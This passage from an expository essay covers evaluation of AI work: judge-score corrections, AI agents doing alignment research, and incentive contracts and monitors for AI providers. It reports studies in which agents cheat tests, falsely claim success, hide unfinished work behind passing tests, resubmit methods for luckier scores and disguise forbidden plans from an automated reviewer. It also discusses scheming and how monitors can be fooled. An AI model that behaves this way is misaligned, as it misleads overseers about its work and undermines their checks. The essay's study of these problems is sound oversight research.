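Fiedler recommends that anyone reporting judge-based scores state whether the scores are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from the model being scored. They should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals, and when comparing models, the difference in J between them. If J is low or differs a lot between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the estimator with the most favourable result.

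Corrected estimates can have wide confidence intervals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They used a tenth of the votes to measure the LLM judge's errors. The 95% intervals for the models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

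They also asked when this correction is more precise than human grades alone. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, their formula implies that it must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it, so whether the correction improves precision depends on the task as well as the judge.

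### When the correction fails

All of these methods need the audited outputs to be chosen at random, or with known probabilities that the developer can use to reweight them. If staff audit the outputs that customers complained about, the sample will contain too many failures of the kind customers notice. Song and colleagues show that when an output's chance of being audited depends on its unseen quality itself, every method they consider is biased, including one that uses only the expert grades.

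The developer must also estimate the correction from audited outputs that she didn't use to build the judge. Suppose she rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with experts on 190 of 200 outputs, then uses the same 200 to estimate the correction. Some of that agreement will be specific to those outputs, so the correction will be too small for the other 9,800. Song and colleagues demonstrated this problem by predicting house prices from satellite images. When they used the same houses to train the predictor and to correct it, the confidence intervals were too narrow.

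The correction also treats the experts' grades as correct, but the studies of reviewers found that human graders miss things too. If experts in the example overlooked a third of the bad outputs, the true pass rate would be 47.5% instead of 65%, and the standard error would not account for the difference. Experts grade only what the developer asks them to grade. If OpenAI had asked its experts only whether GPT-4o's answers were accurate and clear, a correction based on their grades might have missed the flattery as well.

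Finally, a correction can go out of date. The table below shows two things that could happen after the 200 audits in the example. In the first, the model gets worse but the judge's error rates stay the same. In the second, the developer trains the model against the judge, and the share of bad outputs that the judge passes rises from 49% to 70%.

| | Model gets worse | Model learns to pass the judge |
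|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 65% |
| Judge's pass rate | 72.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimate with the old 15-point correction | 57.7% | 72.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate with the old error rates | 50% | 80.5% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works in the first case. It requires only that the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same, whereas the simple correction also requires the share of good outputs to stay the same. But on the original 200 audits, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of about 4.9 points, which is larger than the standard error from using the audits alone.

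In the second case, both old corrections show an improvement that did not happen, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is further from the true value. The Rogan–Gladen formula relies on fixed error rates, which training against a judge is likely to change.

The developer therefore needs new audits after each substantial round of training. Another 200 audits would give a correction of about −22.5 points, with a standard error of 3.3. That is too imprecise to prove that the correction has changed from −15, but she can replace the old correction without that proof. The new one brings the estimated pass rate back to 65%.

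## AI agents doing research that nobody can check quickly

Auditing a judge model's verdicts works only if the experts can tell good work from bad, and in research they often can't, at least not quickly. A firm that gives AI agents a research question can count their experiments and finished papers, and it will notice if a program crashes or a table doesn't add up. But it will probably miss that the data were too narrow to support the conclusion, or that the agents dropped their best idea early. Because most of the errors that matter stay hidden, the two proxy signals are weakest here.

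### What makes a research task hard to check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what a body of experiments implies is often such a task. By contrast, a proof has a clear standard of success because it is either valid or not. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus has no such standard, but people can still judge it easily.

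Experts often disagree about research quality. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

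An agent that writes papers cheaply can exploit noise in acceptance decisions. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, an agent that submits twenty such papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can then report the acceptance without mentioning the rejections.

More reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, all five miss it only 0.24% of the time. But if they miss it because they all hold the same wrong idea, the extra reviewers add nothing. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

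Physicists could correct the mistake because they could test the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that testing works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. It may fail altogether for a firm deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to release, because the first clear feedback could be the disaster the firm wanted to prevent.

### How convincing papers can add up to false confidence

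Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Under a leading proposal, each generation of AI agents would do much of the research needed to make the next generation safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, but argue that the assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

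Researchers can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it misbehaves, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People make mistakes in these judgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch.

Their main reason is that training agents on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. In the invented example below, training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

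| Errors per 100 papers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors (reviewers catch 90%) | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle errors (reviewers catch 10%) | 10 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 10 | 1.8 |
| Errors that remain after review | 10 | 8.2 |

The papers have improved, but the number of errors caught has fallen by 82%, while the number remaining has fallen by only 18%. A principal who still believes that reviewers catch half of all errors will think that about two remain when there are eight. The result could be worse if training also teaches agents to make their errors harder to see.

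AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test to the model. In the future, agents may justify a safety method with concepts that people can't follow, in which case reviewers couldn't find an error however long they looked.

The last part of the argument concerns how pieces of evidence combine. Suppose a principal puts the chance that a model is scheming at 20%, and that ten papers each report a result twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

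0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%,

which is about eighty times higher. Another thousand papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 2% unless they also made the theory itself more credible. None of the papers needs to contain a mistake for this to happen. The principal goes wrong by counting them as separate evidence.

Agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data are likely to share assumptions. Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of a model to share more of them, and expect the overlap to be harder to trace when there are far more papers.

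Their argument is mostly theoretical, and the support for its steps varies.

| Step | Support that Bowkis and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| Agents make misleading errors on hard work | Measurements: on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples |
| Training leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Reasoning about how training works |
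| AI errors are unlike human ones | Examples, and research showing that models can recognise who wrote a text |
| Some arguments will exceed human evaluation | A conjecture about future systems |
| Shared weights and data correlate errors | Reasoning, without a measurement of how strong the correlation is |
| A flood of papers makes reviewers miss more | A review of studies on people's over-reliance on automated advice |

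The measurements in the first row are also less worrying than they look, because many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They make a good case that false confidence could arise in this way, but they don't estimate how likely it is. That would require comparing the undetected errors in AI and human research, which is difficult because those errors are hard to find.

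### Agents that oversell their work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt reports that agents in daily use often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They tend to skip parts that are hard and that a program cannot easily check.

In one case, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing any of the new code. It called this an "additive approach". In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw it fail, and reported the job as done.

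The agents usually told the truth when he asked directly. When he asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. A direct question is therefore a useful check that takes almost no effort, but only as long as the answers stay honest.

Having a second AI agent review the work was of limited help. Reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the kind of cheating it concealed. Their ratings could also correlate poorly with real progress, partly because agents that cheated made less real progress but produced work that looked better.

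Greenblatt's observations come mainly from Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually difficult tasks that agents worked on for long periods without supervision. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. He often can't tell whether a failure came from bad motives or lack of skill, and he doesn't think the agents were deliberately sabotaging anything. He gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree.

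The post is one experienced user's account, with no systematic count of how often each problem occurred. It is best read as a description of what can go wrong when agents work near the limit of their abilities.

Others have a better opinion of current models. A LessWrong commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* thought it very unlikely that today's systems are scheming. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had expected. Two earlier essays by Anthropic researchers are also fairly positive. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) described most models at the time as "pretty well aligned", and Jan Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable.

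These views conflict with Greenblatt's less than they seem to. A model can have no hidden plan and still describe half-finished work as complete. People who mostly give agents work that is easy to check would also see better behaviour than people who give them work that is hard to check.

Wei Dai, replying to Greenblatt, suggested that innocent mistakes may be a more serious danger than overselling. Overselling also happens on easy tasks, where users notice it and complain. If developers fix it, agents may try hard and report honestly but still get hard questions wrong, with answers that look right to everyone, including the agents.

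### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Agents can do useful research when they have a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models, such as deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could read one another's results.

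Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A method that raised a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven progress. For example, closing 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 50%, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives 30%. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall.

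Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each fault secret from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten faults. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost all cases, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best method was the top scorer of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 2 points, the top scorer would appear about 5 points better than it was. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above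 zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the human ideas were easy to beat there. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the figure covers only the cheating they caught. The model that reviewed the code and confirmed suspected cases was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

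In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so few examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than the tests on secret benchmarks.

### The same model without a score

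Kirgis and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 research questions instead of a score to raise. The questions were the central ones from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was how to control the persona a language model adopts. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the input to a model for tabular data has changed in character. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of computing credit for the model and further credit for experiments. It then submitted a paper, which an author of the original reviewed.

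The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues Kirgis surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. A manager tracking throughput and visible errors would have thought the work was going well.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after testing them on small or artificial data sets and presented the failures as findings. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

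The agent in the first project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another AI agent reviewed their drafts on request and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

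Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to test the AI reviewer on, so their results don't show that it can recognise bad research. A reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. In terms of the measures used for judge models, they learned something about the reviewer's specificity (how often it rejects bad papers) but not its sensitivity (how often it accepts good ones).

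They found no significant reward hacking. The agents reported their negative results openly and supplied code to reproduce them. In five cases a helper agent misreported a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. These results are more favourable than Greenblatt's, although they come from a newer model and from agents that knew evaluators would read their work. The papers failed because of poor judgement, which is closer to the danger Dai described.

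A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures, so a quirk of one model probably doesn't explain them. However, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit.

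### Why a measurable target separates the two results

Both experiments used the same model, and in both the agents could write and run the code they needed, but Chen's agents found out within about an hour whether an idea had worked. Suppose 2% of an agent's ideas are good. If the agent can try 150 ideas and score each one reliably, it has a 95% chance of identifying at least one good idea. If it has no scores and picks one of the 150 at random, the chance that the idea is good is still 2%.

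People had also made much of the difficult judgment for Chen's agents in advance by deciding which faults mattered, choosing benchmarks that represented them, and defining success. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle the question and when to give up on an approach. Their AI reviewer judged a draft to be weak, but they couldn't tell from this which of many possible new directions would be better.

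The experiments differed in other ways too. Chen's agents worked in teams and had to beat one-shot proposals, while Kirgis's had to match work that had taken human authors months. A cleaner test would give two groups of agents the same question and provide only one group with a reliable score. Until somebody runs that test, measurability is the most plausible but still unproven explanation for the difference in results.

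Even with a measurable target, someone still has to make the hard judgement of whether a better score on a deception benchmark means that a model will be honest in use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

### Splitting research into parts that people can check

One proposed remedy is to divide a hard question into easier ones, have people judge those, and combine the answers. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI agents argue for opposite answers, and a person needs to judge only the step that decides the dispute.

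Bowkis and colleagues think methods that break research into parts are useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The parts may have to be much easier. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent judgements and a reviewer gets each one right 95% of the time, she gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. Debate avoids this by having her judge a single step, but it works only if one of the agents notices the flaw, and two copies of the same model might both miss it.

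Some parts will also remain matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small model shows about a large one. The answers then have to be combined, and existing methods don't deal well with evidence that shares assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on each other. This would deal with the ten papers in the earlier example if somebody had noticed the theory they shared.

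Greenblatt found that agents were more likely to finish their work when it was split into smaller tasks. Where the problems he describes were worst, a mix of prompts and other measures, such as reviews by a second agent, resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another. He told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected. But he had tailored the prompts and other measures to the specific problem, using his own judgement of what was going wrong. He also noticed that reviewers' judgement seemed to get worse when agents were already using similar reviews to guide their work.

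### Testing agents on questions with withheld answers

A principal can also give agents questions to which someone already knows the answer, as Kirgis and colleagues' method does. These work much like gold questions for labellers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two similar sources of test questions. One is research completed after a model's training data ends. The other is tasks that an expert can check but a non-expert can't, so the expert's verdict shows whether an oversight method helped the non-expert.

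Such tests measure the quality of the research itself, which neither cheap signal can do. They are expensive, however, and a question loses much of its value once the answer is public. Two rejections also prove little about how often agents would fail. By the same calculation as for a run of clean audits, Kirgis and colleagues would need 29 rejections in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10%, each based on days of an expert's time. (The reasons the reviewers gave are more informative than the count.)

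The known answer may also be wrong, or the agent may have found a different good one. The questions can only be ones that people have already answered, so a good result doesn't show how agents would handle questions that nobody has been able to answer.

### Relying on good conduct to carry over

The easiest remedy is to train agents on work that people can check and hope that the same skill and honesty carry over to the rest. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The two tasks are related, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. The developer also can't directly judge the new experiments, which is why she trained the agent to predict test results instead.

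Models write well, even though writing has no clear standard of success. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers were able to train models for it directly. Models' skill at writing is therefore poor evidence that good performance will carry over to work that people misjudge.

The experiments suggest that some qualities carry over to open-ended research better than others. Kirgis's agents kept their engineering skill and most of their honesty in such a project, but lacked the judgement to see that an approach had failed. Greenblatt found that agents became less honest as their work became harder to check. Commercial pressure may not fix these weaknesses. Greenblatt points out that a company could make agents excellent at improving measurable capabilities without making them any better at the research that is hardest to judge.

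A developer can test for carry-over before relying on it. She could train agents only on checkable tasks, then have experts grade their work on research questions whose answers she has withheld. If the agents do badly, she knows not to trust them with questions that nobody can check. If they do well, she still has to assume that their performance will hold up on questions harder than any she could test.

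## Contracts that use a cheap signal to decide when to inspect

If an expert can judge the work but can't check all of it, the principal can use the cheap signal to decide when to pay for an inspection. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies such contracts. In its main example, a client pays an AI provider to write code. The provider can run a weak model or a strong one, and the client can't see which. Compiling the code costs her almost nothing and gives her a little information about its quality. She can learn more by paying a programmer to inspect it.

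### What the contract specifies

The provider is the agent here, and its action i is to choose a model that costs c_i to run. The cheap check then gives signal k with probability q_ik, which depends on the model. If the client inspects, she pays d_k and learns an outcome j, such as the expert's verdict.

The contract fixes an inspection policy and a list of payments. The policy sets p_k = 1 for each signal the client will inspect and p_k = 0 for the others. She pays s_k after a signal she doesn't inspect and t_kj after an inspection with outcome j. No payment can be negative, so bad work can cost the provider its fee but never a fine. The provider's expected pay is

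T_i = Σ_k q_ik × [(1 − p_k) × s_k + p_k × (average of t_kj under action i)],

and it chooses the model with the highest T_i − c_i. The client wants to maximise the value of the work minus T_i and the expected cost of inspections.

### Never, always or only when the code compiles

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the strong model costs the provider 6 more per task than the weak one, an inspection costs 5, and sound code is worth 40 to the client.

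| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 80% | 50% |
| Code compiles and the expert finds it sound | 60% | 10% |

A client who never inspects can base payment only on whether the code compiles. If she pays s when it does, the provider prefers the strong model if 0.8s − 6 ≥ 0.5s, so she must pay 20 each time the code compiles, or 16 per task on average. If she instead pays t only for code the expert finds sound, the condition is 0.6t − 6 ≥ 0.1t, and the payment falls to 12, or 7.2 per task on average.

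| | Never inspect | Always inspect | Inspect if it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment per task | 16 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Average inspection cost | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Total cost | 16 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| Value of the work less the total cost | 8 | 11.8 | 12.8 |

The weak model's code compiles half the time, so a payment for code that compiles is a poor incentive to use the strong model and has to be large. If an inspection costs less than 11, it reduces that payment by more than its cost. The client would pay nothing for code that doesn't compile, whatever the expert found, so inspecting it is a waste. Garbuz and colleagues prove that she can always skip such inspections without losing anything.

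Now suppose the provider adds a small program that makes any code compile without making it correct. The client who never inspects can no longer give the provider a reason to use the strong model, whatever she pays. The client who inspects code that compiles still can, but she now has to inspect everything, which raises her total to 12.2.

A client who inspected only code that failed the cheap check would be worse off, because the same program would keep the expert from ever seeing the weak model's code. A visible error is the natural trigger for an inspection in a two-signal design, but if errors are separable, it sends the expert to the work in which the agent has hidden the least.

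Inspection can also use up all the gains from a deal. In an example from Garbuz and colleagues, good work is worth 2 and costs the provider 1, so two parties who trusted each other would have a surplus of 1 to share. The cheap signal in the example carries no information. If an inspection also costs 1, the client has nothing left after paying for the work and the inspection.

### Why the client must commit in advance

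The client announces the inspection policy before the provider chooses a model, and she has to stick to it afterwards. Suppose she promises to pay 12 for code that an inspection finds sound, and 12 for code that compiles and isn't inspected. Once some code has compiled, inspecting it costs her 14 (5 for the inspection plus an average payment of 9) and skipping the inspection costs her 12, so she would skip it if she were free to. A provider that expects this will use the weak model, which then earns it 6 per task, compared with 3.6 for the strong one.

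She can make her promise credible by agreeing to pay 14 for compiled code that she doesn't inspect, because skipping the inspection then saves her nothing. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same five researchers, analyses contracts of this type. It requires that a client who inspects only some of the time be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, since otherwise the provider would have no reason to believe her.

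### Rare inspections and enormous payments

A client who can commit to inspecting at random seems able to save even more. Suppose she inspects one compiled program in ten, pays 120 if it is sound, and pays nothing for uninspected code. The average payment is still 7.2, but the cost of inspections falls from 4 to 0.4. If she inspects one in a hundred and pays 1,200, the inspection cost falls to 0.04. She can always save more by inspecting less often and paying more for code that passes, so no best contract exists.

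Few providers would accept a 0.6% chance of being paid for a task. Rare, very large fines had a similar problem. Saig and colleagues therefore consider a rule that the client may never pay more after an inspection than she would have paid without one. Random inspection can still help under this rule. If an inspection costs 10 in the example, the client's total cost is 15.2 when she inspects all code that compiles and 16 when she never inspects. Inspecting half of the code that compiles, and paying 15 unless the expert finds a fault, reduces her total cost to 14.5.

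### Finding the best contract

If the cheap check has 20 possible results, there are about a million ways to choose which results trigger an inspection. Saig and colleagues prove that a computer can still find the best contract quickly if the provider has only a few models. With n models, at least one best contract has at most n − 1 non-zero payments, so the client never needs more than n − 1 results to trigger an inspection. With three models and 20 results, there are only 211 policies to try.

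The problem is also easy if the results of the cheap and costly checks are independent given the model, better results are relatively more likely from costlier models, and the client wants the costliest model. At least one optimal contract then pays for at most one result of each check.

Without a small number of models or independent checks, even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In the proof, an agent has many possible shortcuts, and an inspection can expose each one only if it follows one of two particular signal results. The client has to find the smallest set of signal results that would expose every shortcut if each result triggered an inspection. This hardly matters to someone choosing among three models, but it could matter for a coding agent, which may have hundreds of ways to cut corners.

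### Savings on benchmark data

Saig and colleagues also calculated what such contracts would have saved on two existing benchmarks. No provider took part.

The first was AlpacaEval, in which models answer 805 prompts and a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether an answer had more than 250 characters, and the costly one was a human comparison. The researchers assumed that an answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's was worth $2 to the client.

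In the best contract, the client inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins the comparison. She pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. She inspects the short ones because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest model, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. Her gain after all costs was $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best alternative that didn't use length to decide when to inspect.

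The second calculation used SWE-bench and six OpenAI models, with GPT-5 as the one the client wanted. The client ran two tests first and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to run the extra tests after two passes. When tests cost more, the best policy was to run them after two failures, and above a certain cost it was to skip them. Running them after two failures probably costs less because two failures are rarer than two passes. A model that passes each test 65% of the time passes both 42% of the time and fails both only 12%.

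Both calculations assume the client knows how often each model passes each check. A real client would have to measure this first, and again whenever the provider released a new model.

### Restricting access after a bad signal

A firm that runs its own agents has no outside provider to pay, but it can take away an agent's access to tools or data. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent either works honestly or deviates in one of two ways, such as reward hacking or concealment. After each task, a single monitor gives either signal A or signal B. The principal chooses one of these signals as a trigger, reviews a block of n tasks, and restricts access if the trigger appears even once.

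| | Honest | First deviation | Second deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of A on one task | 50% | 40% | 73% |
| Chance of at least one A in three tasks | 87.5% | 78.4% | 98.1% |
| Chance of at least one B in three tasks | 87.5% | 93.6% | 60.6% |

Liu gives the chance of restriction as 1 − (3/5)^n for the first deviation and 1 − (4/15)^n for the second, or 78% and 98% when n = 3. (Liu's text names B as the trigger, but these formulas are correct for A.) Let g be the agent's gain from deviating, L its loss from a restriction, and δ the factor by which a loss counts for less with each task of delay. Liu's condition for deterring the first deviation is

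g ≤ δⁿ × [1 − (3/5)ⁿ] × L.

With L = 100 and δ = 1, the threat of restriction would deter gains of up to 78. But the condition is right only if honest agents never lose their access, and in this example they lose it in 87.5% of blocks. What matters to the agent is how much deviating raises the risk:

g ≤ δⁿ × (chance of restriction if it deviates − chance if it is honest) × L.

The first deviation lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, so no penalty can deter it. The second raises the risk by almost 11 points, so the threat deters it only if the gain is at most about 11, rather than 98. If the principal uses B as the trigger, she deters the first deviation but makes the second less risky than honesty.

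She can do better by judging the whole record. Suppose she reviews 100 tasks and restricts access if A appears fewer than 40 or more than 60 times. An honest agent then loses access about 3.5% of the time, compared with about 46% for the first deviation and over 99% for the second. But she has to wait longer before restricting access. If each task of delay reduces the weight of a loss by 1%, a restriction after 100 tasks has 37% of its full weight.

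In Liu's main result, one of two monitors scores better on a whole set of standard measures of information, but the other leads to better decisions in a simple problem about when to audit. When choosing a monitor, a principal therefore can't rely on a general score of how informative it is, and has to consider which kinds of behaviour she needs to tell apart.

### Whether language models respond to incentives

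The threat of restriction works only if the agent weighs gains against losses. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with real models in a text game. In one version, the model could either earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own or lose k to uncover a hidden hazard that threatened another agent. If it uncovered the hazard, the team succeeded and the model received a share α of a reward of 1. A model that maximized only its own score would therefore look for the hazard when α > 0.35 + k.

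Each model made 3,015 decisions with different values of α and k. Three of the five models in this test switched close to the predicted point.

| Share of decisions in which the model looked | Just below the point | At the point | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, looked more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 looked in 98% of the cases where looking lowered its own score, and Opus 4.8 in 46% of them. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their written reasons they sometimes accepted the loss to protect the other agent. But when Fable 5 played the full game with other agents, it looked 56% of the time when looking was free and only 6% when it cost 0.15. A principal can't assume that a model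 will respond to a price the same way in different situations.

The rewards were only numbers in a prompt, so the experiment shows that some models will follow incentives described to them, but not that a working agent would be more careful in order to keep its access.

Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite Muse Spark's instructions to raise the game score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the model looked for the hazard in only 0.3% of cases, down from 51%. In the standard game, the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one variant and to zero in another. Someone who saw only the original success rate would have thought the agents had become better at checking.

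### Paying for claims

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes giving long-running AI agents a budget, bonuses and permissions that depend on their past results. The bonuses are computing credits the agent can use on later tasks, so it has something to lose. Su compared four schemes in a simulation, with 20 runs of 3,000 tasks each. The net value in the table counts bonuses as if the principal paid them in cash.

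| Simulated scheme | Tasks done correctly | Net value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 5,269 |
| Bonus for each success the agent claims | 54.7% | −3,166 |
| Bonus for verified success, with checks on every task | 63.2% | −766 |
| Full scheme, with checks and resources matched to the task | 81.1% | 6,986 |

Paying for unverified claims cost the principal a great deal and barely changed the quality of the work. Checking every task improved the work, but the checks cost more than the improvement was worth. The full scheme did best, partly because it also gave difficult tasks to stronger models with more permissions.

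This simulation used no language model. Su wrote the rules for how much effort the simulated agent makes and how often it overstates its success, so the results follow from those rules. They agree with the theory but aren't separate evidence for it.

Su also ran two real models 240 times on 60 tasks with checkable answers. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But an agent with more computing power can do better without any incentive, so the improvement doesn't show that the models worked harder for a reward.

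### The provider as the paid party

Under the contracts of Garbuz and colleagues and of Saig and colleagues, the client pays the provider, so it doesn't matter that a model has no wage to lose. Garbuz and colleagues note that no provider has officially acknowledged misreporting which model it used, but Saig and colleagues cite research that found it hard to detect from the answers alone when one model is substituted for another.

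Paying the provider for results may still fail if the client can leave at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a client who pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lowest expected cost per success. In benchmark data the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% at a cost of 8.05. The expected cost of one success is 27.03/0.61 ≈ 44 with Opus and 8.05/0.5 ≈ 16 with Sonnet.

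Paying the provider a large sum only if all tasks succeed does not work either, for a different reason. A client who leaves after the first failure never pays, so the provider has no reason to spend more on a better model. Velasevic and colleagues instead base the payment on how likely each model would be to produce the whole record of results. Their contract keeps the better model worthwhile for the provider no matter when the client leaves, but it needs a larger budget when the two models are hard to tell apart.

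Paying the provider therefore answers the objection about wages well when the provider makes the hidden choice, such as which model or how much computing power to use. It helps less when the best available model makes mistakes that the provider can't prevent. The client also needs enough bargaining power to negotiate her own terms, and the approach doesn't apply to a company that runs its own model.

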